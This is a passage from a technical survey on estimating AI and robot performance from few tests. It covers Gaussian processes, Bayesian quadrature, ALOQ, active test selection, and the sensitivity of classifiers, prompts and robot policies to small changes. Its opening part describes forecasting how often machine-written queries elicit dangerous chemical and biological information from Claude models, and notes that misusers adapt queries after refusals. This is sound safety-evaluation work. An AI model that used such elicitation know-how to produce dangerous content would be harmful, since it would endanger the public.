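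For example, suppose that $Q(100)$ is $10^{-6}$ and $Q(1{,}000)$ is $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, with a tenfold increase in queries. If the line continues, it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase, to about −2.67 at 10,000 queries and −1.78 at 100,000. The worst query would then produce the behaviour about 0.2% of the time among 10,000 queries and 1.7% among 100,000, although the riskiest query in the sample produced it about once in 10,000 answers.

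From the same curve, they estimate the probability that at least one answer shows the behaviour when the model answers each of $n$ queries once:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the elicitation probability of query $i$. This can be high even if no single query is dangerous. Ten thousand queries with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 each produce at least one such answer with a probability of 63%.

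The main experiments tested several 2024 versions of Anthropic's Claude with requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 machine-written queries for each substance. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the elicitation probability of the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases, but some misses were much larger, and the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the sampled queries, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method.

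Most of these tests concerned the probability of one exact sentence. To test the more realistic question of whether an answer contains any useful instructions, the team asked each of 10,000 queries at least 100 times, for fewer substances. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed one half.

The forecast is too low when the sample contains none of the most dangerous kind of query. Suppose that one query in 20,000 uses a trick that nearly always works, and the rest are harmless or nearly so. A sample of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of missing the trick, and the ten highest values then don't reflect it. The trick would appear about four or five times among 90,000 queries in deployment.

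Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same distribution, so their error figures do not account for a change in users. People who want to misuse a model can also adapt their queries to what it has refused, which would make a forecast from old queries too low. The researchers suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability while the model is in use, when a developer can update the forecast with real queries and need not extrapolate as far.

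## Predicting performance between test points with a Gaussian process

If the grasping robot succeeds in 90% of grasps with the table at 75 cm, most testers would expect a similar success rate at 80 cm and be much less sure about 95 cm. A Gaussian process expresses this judgment as probabilities, giving a predicted score and a standard deviation at every untested condition, whereas a Lipschitz constant sets hard limits on the score without distinguishing between the values inside them. Bayesian quadrature averages the Gaussian process's predictions over the deployment distribution to estimate average performance with an error bar. According to *Bayesian Quadrature* (Mahsereci and Karvonen, 2026), the method became popular in the late 1980s through the work of Persi Diaconis and Anthony O'Hagan.

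### A probability distribution over functions

The tester starts with two choices. The mean function $m(x)$ gives the score expected at each condition before any tests. The kernel $k(x,x')$ gives the covariance between the scores at two conditions, which measures how closely they vary together. The model then treats the scores at any finite set of conditions as one draw from a joint normal distribution with these means and covariances. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

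$$k(x,x')=\sigma^2\exp\!\left(-\frac{|x-x'|^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the score at any one condition before testing. The lengthscale $\ell$ sets how far apart two conditions can be before their scores have little to do with each other.

Suppose the tester expects a success rate of 0.7 at every table height, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and sets the lengthscale to 10 cm. The correlation between the success rates at 75 and 80 cm is then $e^{-25/200}$, or 0.88. A score of 0.9 at 75 cm is 0.2 above expectation, so the prediction at 80 cm rises to 0.7 + 0.88 × 0.2 = 0.88, and its standard deviation falls from 0.20 to 0.09. At 95 cm the correlation is only 0.14, so the prediction rises only to 0.73 and the standard deviation hardly changes.

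With $n$ tests, the prediction and its variance at condition $x$ are

$$m(x)+\mathbf k(x)^{\top}K^{-1}(\mathbf y-\mathbf m)\qquad\text{and}\qquad k(x,x)-\mathbf k(x)^{\top}K^{-1}\mathbf k(x).$$

Here $\mathbf y$ lists the scores, $\mathbf m$ lists the scores expected before testing, $\mathbf k(x)$ holds the covariances between $x$ and the test points, and $K$ is the matrix of covariances among the test points. Multiplying by the inverse of $K$ discounts tests that largely repeat each other, such as two at almost the same height. If the scores are noisy, the tester adds the noise variance to the diagonal of $K$, and the predicted curve passes near the scores instead of through them.

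The kernel determines which kinds of curve are likely under the model. Curves drawn using a squared exponential kernel are very smooth. The Matérn family has an extra parameter that allows rougher curves, and the kernel $\min(x,x')$ produces the jagged paths of Brownian motion. When there are several factors, each can have its own lengthscale, and a long lengthscale means that the score changes little as that factor varies.

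### From predictions to an average

A weighted sum of jointly normal quantities is itself normal, and average performance is the limit of such sums. The average and the scores are therefore jointly normal too. The covariance between the average and the score at test point $x_i$ is

$$z_i=\int k(x,x_i)\,p(x)\,dx .$$

The same rule that predicts the score at one condition now predicts the average:

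$$\hat\mu=\int m(x)\,p(x)\,dx+\mathbf z^{\top}K^{-1}(\mathbf y-\mathbf m),$$

$$V=\iint k(x,x')\,p(x)\,p(x')\,dx\,dx'-\mathbf z^{\top}K^{-1}\mathbf z .$$

This is a quadrature rule with weights $\mathbf w=K^{-1}\mathbf z$, applied to the differences between the observed and expected scores. *On the positivity and magnitudes of Bayesian quadrature weights* (2018) interprets each weight as the average of the curve that the model would predict if that test point had a score of 1 and all others had 0.

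Two tests are enough to show the calculation. Let only the light vary, from 0 (fully lit) to 1 (dark), with all values equally likely. The tester knows that the robot always succeeds in full light and sets $m(x)=1$ and $k(x,x')=\min(x,x')$, so the uncertainty is 0 at full light and grows towards the dark. With tests at 0.5 and 1,

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathbf z=\begin{pmatrix}0.375\\0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathbf w=\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

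The robot with success rate $1-x^2$ scores 0.75 at x = 0.5 and 0 at x = 1, which are 0.25 and 1 below the expected value of 1. The estimated average is therefore 1 − 0.5 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.625, compared with a true average of 0.667. The double integral of the kernel is 1/3, so the variance is 1/3 − (0.375 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 1/48. The standard deviation is 0.144, which gives a 95% range of 0.34 to 0.91.

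With this kernel, the predictions are straight lines between the known values, so the estimate matches the trapezoidal rule with points at 0, 0.5 and 1. If the tester had to estimate each success rate from ten grasps, with a noise variance of about 0.02, the weights would change to 0.47 for the middle point and 0.26 for each endpoint, and the standard deviation would rise to 0.164.

Bayesian quadrature works with any test points, including random draws and low-discrepancy points. Mahsereci and Karvonen name two practical obstacles. The first is that the integrals $z_i$ have exact formulas only for some combinations of kernel and deployment distribution. For the others, the tester can average over thousands of draws from $p(x)$, which is quick because it requires predictions but no robot runs. The second is that the tester must solve a system of $n$ equations. Doubling the number of tests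 multiplies the computation by about eight, but it is still negligible for a hundred robot trials. According to the survey, Bayesian quadrature can never be as general as random sampling, because it depends on a statistical model.

### Why the error bar ignores the scores

The formula for $V$ contains no scores, so in the two-point example the standard deviation would have been 0.144 whether the robot succeeded every time or never. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) explains this geometrically. The unknown average is the sum of a part that the scores determine and a remainder that is statistically independent of them. The error bar measures the spread of the remainder, so it doesn't depend on the scores.

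The same number also has a meaning without probabilities. Each kernel defines a class of functions, and when there is no noise and the kernel is fixed, the variance equals the square of the largest error over that class. For the Brownian kernel, write $g(x)$ for the difference between the true success rate and the expected one. The class contains every $g$ with

$$g(0)=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\int_0^1 g'(x)^2\,dx\le 1 .$$

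The worst member is a fooling function, like those behind the minimax bounds. It is 0 at both test points and bulges between them as far as the limit on its slope allows. Its two parabolic arcs peak at 0.217, and its average is 0.144, exactly the standard deviation from the two-point example. *On the positivity and magnitudes of Bayesian quadrature weights* adds that, for given test points, any other weights would make the largest error bigger. A tester who believes the probabilities and one who accepts only the class of functions would therefore report the same estimate and margin. *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (2018) similarly interprets the error bar at a single condition as a worst-case error.

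The margin can be relied on only if the robot's success rate belongs to the assumed class. For the robot with success rate $1-x^2$, the integral of the squared slope is 4/3, which is over the limit of 1. The largest possible error grows with the square root of this integral, so the bound for this robot is 0.167, and the actual error is 0.042. For the robot that works well until it is almost dark, with success rate $1-x^{20}$, the integral is about 10. Its scores at the two test points are almost exactly 1 and 0, so the estimate is 0.75, while the true average is 0.952. The error of 0.202 exceeds the standard deviation but is still inside the 95% range. A success rate with a sudden jump is outside the class no matter how high the limit is set.

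### Letting the scores change the model

Since a fixed kernel gives the same error bar whatever the scores are, testers usually fit the kernel to the scores. Suppose the tester multiplies the Brownian kernel by an unknown $\sigma^2$ and picks the value that makes the observed scores most probable. That value is the average, over the intervals between neighbouring points, of the squared change in score divided by the interval's width.

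For the robot with success rate $1-x^2$, the two intervals give 0.125 and 1.125, which average 0.625 and shrink the error bar from 0.144 to 0.114. For the robot with the late drop, they give 0 and 2, which average 1, so the error bar stays at 0.144, although the actual error is nearly five times the first robot's. A robot that scored 1 at both test points would get $\sigma^2=0$ and an error bar of 0 after only two tests. Averaging over many plausible values of $\sigma^2$, weighted by a prior distribution, avoids this false certainty, but the result then depends on the prior.

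The tester can also transform the inputs. Measuring the light on a new scale, $u=x^{20}$, turns the success rate $1-x^{20}$ into the straight line $1-u$. With the Brownian kernel on this scale, the same two tests give the correct average, 0.952. The new scale stretches the range near darkness, where the success rate changes, and compresses the rest. But many other curves also fit the two scores of 1 and 0, so these scores cannot establish that the right exponent is 20. The tester needs more tests near the drop or some prior knowledge of where it is.

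One can also pass the Gaussian process's output through an S-shaped curve, which prevents it from giving probability to success rates below 0 or above 1. The uncertainty about the average then depends on the scores, because a predicted success rate near 1 has less room to vary than one near 0.5. Mahsereci and Karvonen classify such methods separately because the distribution of the integral is no longer normal and usually has to be approximated.

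### Choosing the next test

Because the variance formula contains no scores, a tester can calculate how much any candidate test would reduce the uncertainty before running it. At least three rules are in use:

- Test where the score itself is most uncertain.
- Test where the result will most reduce the uncertainty averaged over all conditions.
- Test where the result will most reduce $V$, the uncertainty about average performance.

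The first two rules are designed to make the map accurate, and only the third is designed to estimate the integral. The table applies them to the Brownian motion example, choosing one test at a time. The last row shows the best pair of points when the tester chooses both together. The estimates are for the robot with success rate $1-x^2$, whose true average is 0.667.

| Rule | First test | Error bar after it | Second test | Error bar after both | Estimate |
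|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest uncertainty at a point | 1 | 0.289 | 0.5 | 0.144 | 0.625 |
| Lowest average uncertainty | 0.75 | 0.201 | 0.375 | 0.118 | 0.701 |
| Lowest uncertainty about the integral | 0.667 | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.136 | 0.741 |
| Both tests planned together | – | – | 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.115 | 0.680 |

The robot's success rate is most uncertain in complete darkness, at the end of the range. But a test there has neighbouring conditions on only one side, so it reduces the uncertainty about the average by less than a test at 0.667 would. Testing wherever the success rate is most uncertain also doesn't account for the deployment distribution, so it can select conditions that rarely occur.

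The rule for the integral is best for a single test, but after two tests the rule for average uncertainty does better. Choosing each test as though it were the last can leave the tester with worse options for the next one. A smaller error bar also doesn't guarantee a smaller error. After two tests, the third rule has a smaller error bar than the first, but its estimate for this robot is further off.

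With a fixed kernel, all these choices could be made before the first run, because the scores would not affect them. The choices adapt to the results once the scores are used to update the kernel or the transformation. For example, a few early scores may suggest that the success rate changes faster with light than with table height, and later tests will then vary the light more.

### ALOQ and rare failures

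ALOQ, short for alternating optimisation and quadrature, uses the rule for the integral while looking for a good policy. Paul, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues introduced it in *Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control* (2016) and extended it in *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Bayesian Optimisation and Quadrature* (2020). They assume a simulator in which the tester can set conditions that nobody controls in use, such as the distance to a wall. Each round has four steps:

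1. Fit a Gaussian process to all runs so far, with the policy's settings and the condition both as inputs.
2. For each candidate policy, average the predictions over the deployment distribution. Pick the policy with the highest predicted average plus a multiple of its standard deviation, so that uncertain policies also get a chance.
3. Run this policy under the condition that will most reduce the uncertainty about its average.
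4. Take the policy that now has the highest predicted average among those already tried, and run it once more under a condition chosen by the same rule.

The team also tried testing each policy where its score was most uncertain, and found that this worked worse.

Rare, high-cost failures are hard to model with a squared exponential kernel because it has the same lengthscale everywhere. In one task, the cost was 2,500 for a collision and otherwise 100 times the arm's distance from its target, so it changed gradually over most conditions and sharply over a few. A lengthscale short enough to fit the sharp changes is too short for the rest of the range. ALOQ therefore transforms each input with the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, whose two parameters allow it to stretch either end of the range or the middle. The scale $u=x^{20}$ used above is one member of this family.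 In every round, ALOQ estimates these parameters and the lengthscales from the scores.

The main experiments used a simulated arm with three joints. In the collision task, a wall could stand in any of 20 places. It had a 0.75% probability of being in each of the ten places nearest the arm, and an 82% probability of being in one of the three furthest. In the breakage task, certain angles of the first joint had a 5% chance of breaking it, at a cost of 2,000. The table gives the expected cost of the policy that each method finally chose, over 20 repetitions.

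| Method | Collision, median | Collision, upper quartile | Breakage, median | Breakage, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOQ | 8.9 | 22.3 | 7.7 | 16.7 |
| ALOQ with random conditions | 16.4 | 25.1 | 15.4 | 102.7 |
| ALOQ without transformed inputs | 17.3 | 21.0 | 18.9 | 34.0 |
| ALOQ without the second run | 74.1 | 221.9 | 17.1 | 110.0 |
| Random conditions treated as noise | 40.0 | 42.1 | 100.6 | 106.7 |
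| Williams, Santner and Notz's method of 2000 | 36.8 | 65.2 | 100.5 | 103.2 |
| REINFORCE | 32.3 | 41.5 | 94.5 | 97.2 |
| TRPO | 28.3 | 28.6 | 148.0 | 150.0 |

REINFORCE and TRPO improve a policy by trial and error. Both solved the tasks when there was no wall and no risk of breakage. When the tasks included these rare failures, both settled on poor policies and did not recover within 10,000 simulator runs, because they did not encounter the failures often enough.

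Choosing the conditions instead of drawing them at random roughly halved the median cost in both tasks. Transforming the inputs had a similar effect on the median, but in the collision task the upper quartile was slightly better without it. Leaving out the second run worsened the results most in that task, which suggests that repeated checks of the leading policy mattered at least as much as the kernel. Neither the transformation nor the second run helped on a standard test function without rare failures.

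In another experiment, the friction in the joints was unknown, so the team inferred a deployment distribution for it from simulated trial runs. Over 1,000 draws from that distribution, the average cost was 19.8 for ALOQ's policy, 28.8 for a policy tuned to the most probable friction, and 26.0 for ALOQ with random conditions. Costs of 70 or more occurred in 0.2% of runs with ALOQ's policy, 4.2% with the policy tuned to the most probable friction, and 5.5% with ALOQ with random conditions.

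The team also chose a gait for a six-legged robot that might lose or damage any of four legs. When damage occurred, ALOQ's gait had an expected return of 77.7 in simulation, compared with 65.5 for the gait that was best for an undamaged robot. ALOQ's gait also did better on the real robot, but both gaits performed worse there than in simulation. An undamaged robot walked more than a metre in the simulator but at most 0.75 m in reality.

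TALOQ, a 2020 extension of ALOQ, addresses this gap by adding an input that records whether a run was in the simulator or on the real machine. The lengthscale of that input reflects how well the simulator predicts reality. TALOQ calculates how much a simulated run would reduce uncertainty about real performance, compared with a real run, and weighs this against the resources each requires. In the test, an arm with a 5% chance of a stuck joint had to strike a hanging ball at a set speed. Policies that ALOQ learned only in simulation had a median return of 4.2 on the real arm. In three repetitions limited to 200 runs each, TALOQ found policies with returns of 28, 89 and 94, after 13, 34 and 48 real runs respectively.

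All these results measure the quality of the chosen policy. A method can choose well with inaccurate estimates of the averages, as long as it ranks the best policy first. Paul and colleagues also give no proof that ALOQ converges. They rely on their experiments because the guarantees they cite require a fixed kernel or test points that were not chosen adaptively.

### Replaying 2,331 trials on a real arm

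Liao and colleagues tested similar rules on physical trials. They further trained π0, a policy that takes a written instruction and camera images, on 120 to 160 demonstrations per task. The tasks were to pick up a blue block, set a cup upright, and take the lid off a pot and put a green block in it. They varied the table height, the camera viewpoint, and the object's position on an 11 × 11 grid. The arm could reach only 86 to 93 of the 121 positions, depending on the table height. This left 804 conditions for each of the first two tasks and 723 for the third, and the team ran the robot once under each condition.

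With all 2,331 results recorded, the team could replay different ways of testing without moving the robot again. Each replay was limited to 100 trials. The first 30 were random, to give the surrogate initial data, and a rule chose the other 70. For comparison, the team also chose all 100 trials at random and then fitted a Gaussian process to the results. After each trial, the team compared the surrogate's predictions with the recorded scores under all conditions.

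They tried several surrogates besides the Gaussian process, including a deep ensemble, a group of neural networks trained from different random starting points. They also tried several rules for choosing the next test, such as picking the point where the surrogate is most uncertain or the point that would leave the lowest average uncertainty. Another rule, called BALD, picks conditions where different versions of the surrogate are each confident but disagree. Such disagreement points to something the surrogate has yet to learn, while uncertainty shared by all versions may only reflect noise.

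The team called random testing a strong baseline, but most of the active methods matched or beat it. They typically reached its lowest root-mean-square error with 20 to 40 fewer trials out of 100, which saves 20 to 40 minutes per task at about a minute per trial. On a second measure, the saving was 50 to 65 trials. This measure is based on how much probability the surrogate gave to the scores that occurred, so it penalises overconfident error bars. The active methods' results also varied less between replays. The deep ensemble with BALD did best on the two measures together. The two variance-based rules did about as well on root-mean-square error but worse on the second measure.

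These savings concern the accuracy of the performance map and do not carry over directly to the average. The team excluded one rule designed for estimating an overall mean, partly because they cared more about the score at every condition. The error in the average can't exceed the map's root-mean-square error, but it can be far smaller. If the errors at 804 conditions had a typical size of 0.3 and were independent, with an average of zero, they would largely cancel and leave an error of about 0.01 in the average. If they all had the same sign and size, the average would be off by 0.3. A testing rule that improves the map by a fifth may therefore improve the average by more, by less or not at all.

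Random testing also has an advantage that the comparison leaves out, because the plain mean of its scores is an unbiased estimate of the average and needs no surrogate. If the scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, have a standard deviation of 0.4 across conditions, the mean of 100 random trials out of 804 has a typical error of 0.037. The plain mean of 70 actively chosen trials may be biased, because the selection rule may have favoured difficult conditions. An active tester therefore has to trust the average of the surrogate's predictions or correct it with extra random tests.

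The surrogates reproduced the main patterns in the robot's performance. The object's position had the largest effect on the score, followed by the camera viewpoint and then the table height. This order depends on how far each factor moved, which was about 6 inches for the object, 2.5 feet for the camera and 1 inch for the table. When two factors changed together, the drop in performance was roughly the sum of the separate drops.

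The team also used a surrogate to decide which conditions the robot needed more training on. They collected new demonstrations either at conditions where the robot had failed during testing or at conditions where the surrogate confidently predicted failure. Training on the observed failures helped more. In the cup task, it raised the mean score by 0.61 points out of 3, compared with 0.45 for the predicted failures. The predicted failures were the harder conditions, but training on them improved performance less under other conditions.

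### Many tasks and several policies

Laboratories often have to test several policies on dozens of tasks, and rearranging the scene between tasks can take longer than a trial. *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (Anwar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used a neural network as a surrogate to predict each policy's performance on each task. The network received a numerical summary of the task's written description, with extra weight on the verb, so a policy's results at picking up an apple could inform the prediction for picking up an orange.

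Their rule is also BALD, but it divides the expected information by a term that grows with the effort of changing the scene. One choice in ten is random. The tester runs the selected policy three times on the selected task, retrains the surrogate and repeats. Liao and colleagues later included this combination of surrogate and rule in their comparison as the most advanced existing method.

Anwar and colleagues replayed four sets of results:

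| Source | Tasks | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| HAMSTER, real robot | 81 | 5 |
| OpenVLA, real robots | 29 | 4 |
| MetaWorld, simulated | 50 | 10 |
| MetaWorld, one policy at different stages of training | 50 | 11 |

The team ran each replay for 1,500 trials and repeated it with three random seeds. The method was only marginally better than random choice at predicting the full spread of outcomes for each pair. It had a clearer advantage in estimating each pair's mean outcome, often with less evaluation effort than random choice. When there were few policies, as in the two real-robot collections, choosing a task and running every policy on it generally took less effort. In MetaWorld, choosing individual pairs usually gave more accurate means for the same effort.

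The means are closer to what a buyer wants than the full spread, but the study averaged the error over separate policy-task pairs. It did not measure the error in one policy's average across all tasks, where errors on different tasks could cancel. In the HAMSTER collection, each policy had attempted each task only once, so the "true" mean for each pair was a single result.

Task descriptions helped but captured only part of what the tasks had in common. To estimate an upper limit, the team gave the surrogate task summaries that had been fitted in advance to all the results. These predicted outcomes better than any summary based on language. The team suggests that the missing information may be in the scene, since the surrogate was never given the robot's first camera image. They had chosen a neural network over a Gaussian process because Gaussian processes typically do not scale to larger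 inputs.

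## Whether performance changes smoothly with conditions

Quadrature rules and Gaussian processes give good estimates from a few tests only if performance changes little between neighbouring test points. A neural network computes a continuous function of its input, but this guarantees very little about how its success rate changes from one point to the next.

### From continuous outputs to sudden failures

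The argument from continuity mixes up three claims:

- The network's output is a continuous function of its input.
- The system's score is a continuous function of the condition.
- The score changes slowly enough for neighbouring tests to inform each other.

The claim about outputs holds for most networks, because they consist of multiplications, additions and simple functions without jumps. The change in the output can therefore be made as small as we like by making the change in the camera image small enough. But continuity does not determine how small the image change must be, and a slight change in the condition can change the image a great deal. If the camera turns by a fraction of a degree, the edge of a white block moves by a pixel, and every pixel along that edge goes from dark to light. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) point out in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*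 that a small rotation or shift can leave a picture looking the same to a person but change it greatly when measured pixel by pixel.

The score may change abruptly even if the network's output changes smoothly with the condition, because success usually has a threshold. Suppose the gripper must close within 6 mm of the block's centre, and the aiming error grows steadily from 0 to 10 mm as the camera tilt $x$ goes from 0 to 1. The success rate is then 1 for tilts below 0.6 and 0 above.

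A continuous score can also change too steeply for the bound to be useful. If the success rate fell from 1 to 0 between tilts of 0.600 and 0.601, its Lipschitz constant would be 1,000. The bound for ten midpoints, $L/(4n)$, would then be 25, which is useless because scores lie between 0 and 1. Long runs can produce slopes like this. The policy receives a new image after each movement, so an early error affects every later step. If each step enlarges an error by 10%, a deviation of 0.1 mm grows to 12 mm after 50 steps, which is twice the gripper's tolerance.

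### One jump in one dimension

If all tilts are equally likely, the robot that fails above a tilt of 0.6 has an average performance of 0.6. Simpson's rule, with test points at 0, 1/2 and 1, gives 1/6 + 2/3 + 0 = 0.83, and would give the same estimate for any other failure threshold between 0.5 and 1. Moving the threshold from 0.51 to 0.49 lowers the true average by 0.02 but lowers the estimate from 0.83 to 0.17, because the middle test point has two thirds of the weight.

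Testing at the midpoints of $n$ equal cells keeps the error in the estimated average to at most $1/(2n)$. In every cell without the jump, the score at the midpoint is right for the whole cell. In the cell with the jump, it is wrong only for the part beyond the jump from the midpoint, which is at most half the cell, or $1/(2n)$ wide. Three midpoints give an estimate of 0.67 for this robot, and fifty guarantee an error of at most 0.01 wherever the jump is. Fifty random tilts would have a typical error of 0.07.

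A single jump in one dimension is therefore no reason to give up chosen test points. With $k$ jumps, the bound becomes $k/(2n)$. A tester who knows that there is exactly one jump, with success below it and failure above, can do better by repeatedly testing the midpoint of the interval that must contain the jump. Without noise, six tests narrow the jump to an interval of width 1/64, and the estimated average is then off by at most 1/128. But this procedure never revisits the parts of the range it has ruled out, so it would miss a second region of failure there.

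### Failure bands between the test points

Suppose instead that the robot succeeds at every tilt except those between 0.61 and 0.64, where a reflection from the table hides the block. If the tester tries the ten midpoints 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, all of them miss this band. The tester sees ten perfect scores and estimates an average of 1, but the true average is 0.97. A Gaussian process with a long lengthscale would also predict success in the band, with a small error bar.

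This causes only a small error in the average, equal to the width of the band, but the largest possible error in the worst-case score, since the tester reports 1 when the true value is 0.

Several bands can also pull the true average far below the estimate. With a band of width 0.09 in each of the nine gaps between the test points, the ten scores would still be perfect, but the true average would be 0.19. The limit of $k/(2n)$ still holds, but with 18 jumps and ten points it is 0.9, so it excludes hardly anything.

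Random tests are not much better at finding a narrow band of failures. Ten random tests have a 74% chance of missing a band of width 0.03, and a hundred have a 5% chance. But the guarantee from random tests allows for hidden failures. If all ten tests succeed, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the average is at least 0.74.

### Small shifts, rotations and changes of pose

Researchers first looked for such bands in image classifiers. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured how often a one-pixel change alters a network's answer, using six networks and 1,000 random photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. In one test they moved the cropping window diagonally by a pixel. In three others they shrank the photograph to about 100 pixels, put it on a larger black or filled-in background, and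 then moved or enlarged it by a pixel. People could not see the difference, but the network's top answer changed in up to 30% of cases. For ResNet50, a widely used network, the rate was 6% or 14% with ordinary crops, depending on which trained version they used, and 20% or 29% with shrunken photographs on black. Each test applied the same small change to every photograph, rather than searching for harmful shifts.

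They trace much of the problem to subsampling. To save computation, many networks discard values at several stages, for example by keeping only every second one. A detector that responds only when a dog's eye is exactly central may then respond when the eye is on an even pixel but not when it is on an odd one. After all its stages, one of the networks keeps only one position in 60 in each direction, so only one shift in 3,600 is certain to leave the answer unchanged. A tester who shifted images in steps of 60 pixels would find this network perfectly stable. Equally spaced test points can miss failures in this way whenever the failures recur at regular intervals.

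Roughness also depended on the photograph. The top answer hardly ever changed for pictures that closely resembled the training photographs, but it changed nearly 30% of the time for unusual ones, even with ordinary crops. Tests under familiar conditions can therefore make a system look smoother than it is elsewhere. Blurring the values before subsampling only partly helped, and the labels of shrunken photographs still changed about 15% of the time. A network without subsampling was perfectly stable on very small images, but it requires too much computation on larger ones.

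The effect persists in later networks. *Lost in Translation* (2024) tested several, the most accurate of which was DINOv2, a large vision model. With a nearest-neighbour readout, DINOv2's output stayed the same for less than 85% of random one-pixel shifts. When an adversary chose the shift, the figure was below 63%.

Engstrom and colleagues used larger changes, rotating images by up to 30 degrees and shifting them by up to about 10% of their size. An ImageNet classifier was right for 76% of the original images and 63% of randomly transformed ones. When they tried 775 combinations of rotation and shift on each image, the classifier was right under all of them for only 31% of images. For the remaining images, it was right under a little less than half of the random transformations, on average, so for many of them the result depended on the exact angle and position.

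For individual images, the angles that caused errors often fell in several separate ranges. The usual search method, which follows the slope of the network's error towards worse results, therefore worked poorly. It reduced accuracy only to 63%, while picking the worst of ten random transformations reduced it to 48%.

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 30 three-dimensional models of objects, such as a school bus and a traffic light, in different poses and showed the images to the Inception-v3 classifier. It was right 83% of the time from ordinary viewpoints, but its median accuracy across the 30 objects was 3% when their positions and orientations were random. In this case, the classifier succeeds only in a narrow range of poses, which a few test points could easily miss altogether.

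They also started from poses that the classifier recognised and varied one coordinate at a time, trying 100 random values for each. The smallest change that caused an error was typically 8 to 10 degrees of rotation, or a shift of 2 pixels sideways or 4.5 pixels vertically. The true distance to the nearest error may be shorter, because 100 random angles leave gaps of several degrees. The 3% is an average over random orientations, including some that are rare on roads, such as a bus standing on its front end, so it doesn't reflect the distribution a self-driving car will meet. The sensitivity to a turn of 8 degrees could still matter on an ordinary street.

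### When averaging makes the curve smooth

Most of these results concern single images, while the performance function $f$ is an expected score. If the condition $x$ is the camera's position, $f(x)$ averages over everything else that varies between grasps, such as the block's position, the pattern on the table and the sensor's noise. This averaging can make $f$ smooth even if every individual outcome changes abruptly with $x$.

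Suppose a one-pixel shift changes whether the classifier is right on 300 of 1,000 photographs. If each change is independent and as likely to correct an error as to cause one, the number of right answers typically changes by about $\sqrt{300}$, or 17. Accuracy then changes by about 1.7 percentage points, even though 30% of the individual results have changed.

The same happens to the jump in the robot's success rate at 0.6 if the tilt at which it starts to fail depends on where the block lies. If that tilt is spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.8, the success rate falls linearly from 1 to 0 over this range, with a slope of −2.5, and the average is still 0.6. Simpson's rule now gives 1/6 + (2/3) × 0.75 + 0 = 0.67, an error of 0.07 instead of 0.23.

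To benefit from this, the tester has to draw a new block position for every grasp. If the block stayed in one place, the jump would return and the estimate would apply only to that place. Drawing new positions replaces the jump with random variation between grasps, which no choice of tilts can remove. At a tilt of 0.5, for example, a single grasp succeeds with probability 0.75, so the tester needs many grasps to measure the success rate there.

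Averaging smooths the curve only if incidental differences make the individual jumps occur at different conditions. If the gripper obstructs the camera's view at the same angle wherever the block lies, the individual jumps all occur at that angle, and the average jumps there too.

The layout of a prompt has a similar effect on language models. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied details that don't change a prompt's meaning, such as capitalization, spacing, the punctuation after a label, and the numbering of answer options. They compared ten random formats for each of 53 tasks. The median gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points of accuracy, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points and a largest gap of 56 points, over 320 formats.

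Each accuracy is an average over a whole dataset, which the experimenters assumed contained 1,000 examples, so the differences remain even after averaging over questions. Some of the typical gap may be chance, because the best of ten noisy results always exceeds the worst. If the ten accuracies were near 50% and came from separate samples of 1,000 questions, noise alone would produce a gap of about 5 points. The formats were tested on the same questions, which should make the chance differences smaller. Noise cannot explain gaps of 50 points or more.

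Changing the format could even reverse a comparison. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points with one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least 2 points with another. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant. Sclar and colleagues also found that a format that suits one model often doesn't suit another, so no single format is neutral. Their models date from 2022 and 2023, so the gaps may not be the same size for later models. For any model, a tester can account for the effect of format by treating it as part of the condition and drawing it at random along with the question.

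### Robot policies with changed cameras and starting poses

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides more recent measurements for robot policies. It takes LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks on which many policies succeed more than 90% of the time, and changes one of seven factors at a time: the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the light, the background, image noise and the layout of the objects. The resulting benchmark has 10,030 variants.

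Several groups used it in 2026. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) tested a policy that describes its movements relative to the camera's view, and *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested one that separates planning from movement. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested a policy called ABot-M0, and *ΔWAM* (2026) tested one that also learns to predict how the scene will change. The table gives success rates in percent, with a dash where no figure is available.

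| Policy | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Light | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, in Fei and colleagues | 94.2 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 85.0 | 58.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, in Fei and colleagues | 97.1 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 88.7 | 79.5 |
| *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* | – | 69.7 | 66.0 | 98.3 | 80.1 |
| *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural* | 88.6 | 9.8 | – | – | – |
| *RoboSeed* | 96.8 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 94.9 | 83.9 |
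| *ΔWAM* | 98.2 | 60.9 | 96.2 | – | 91.2 |

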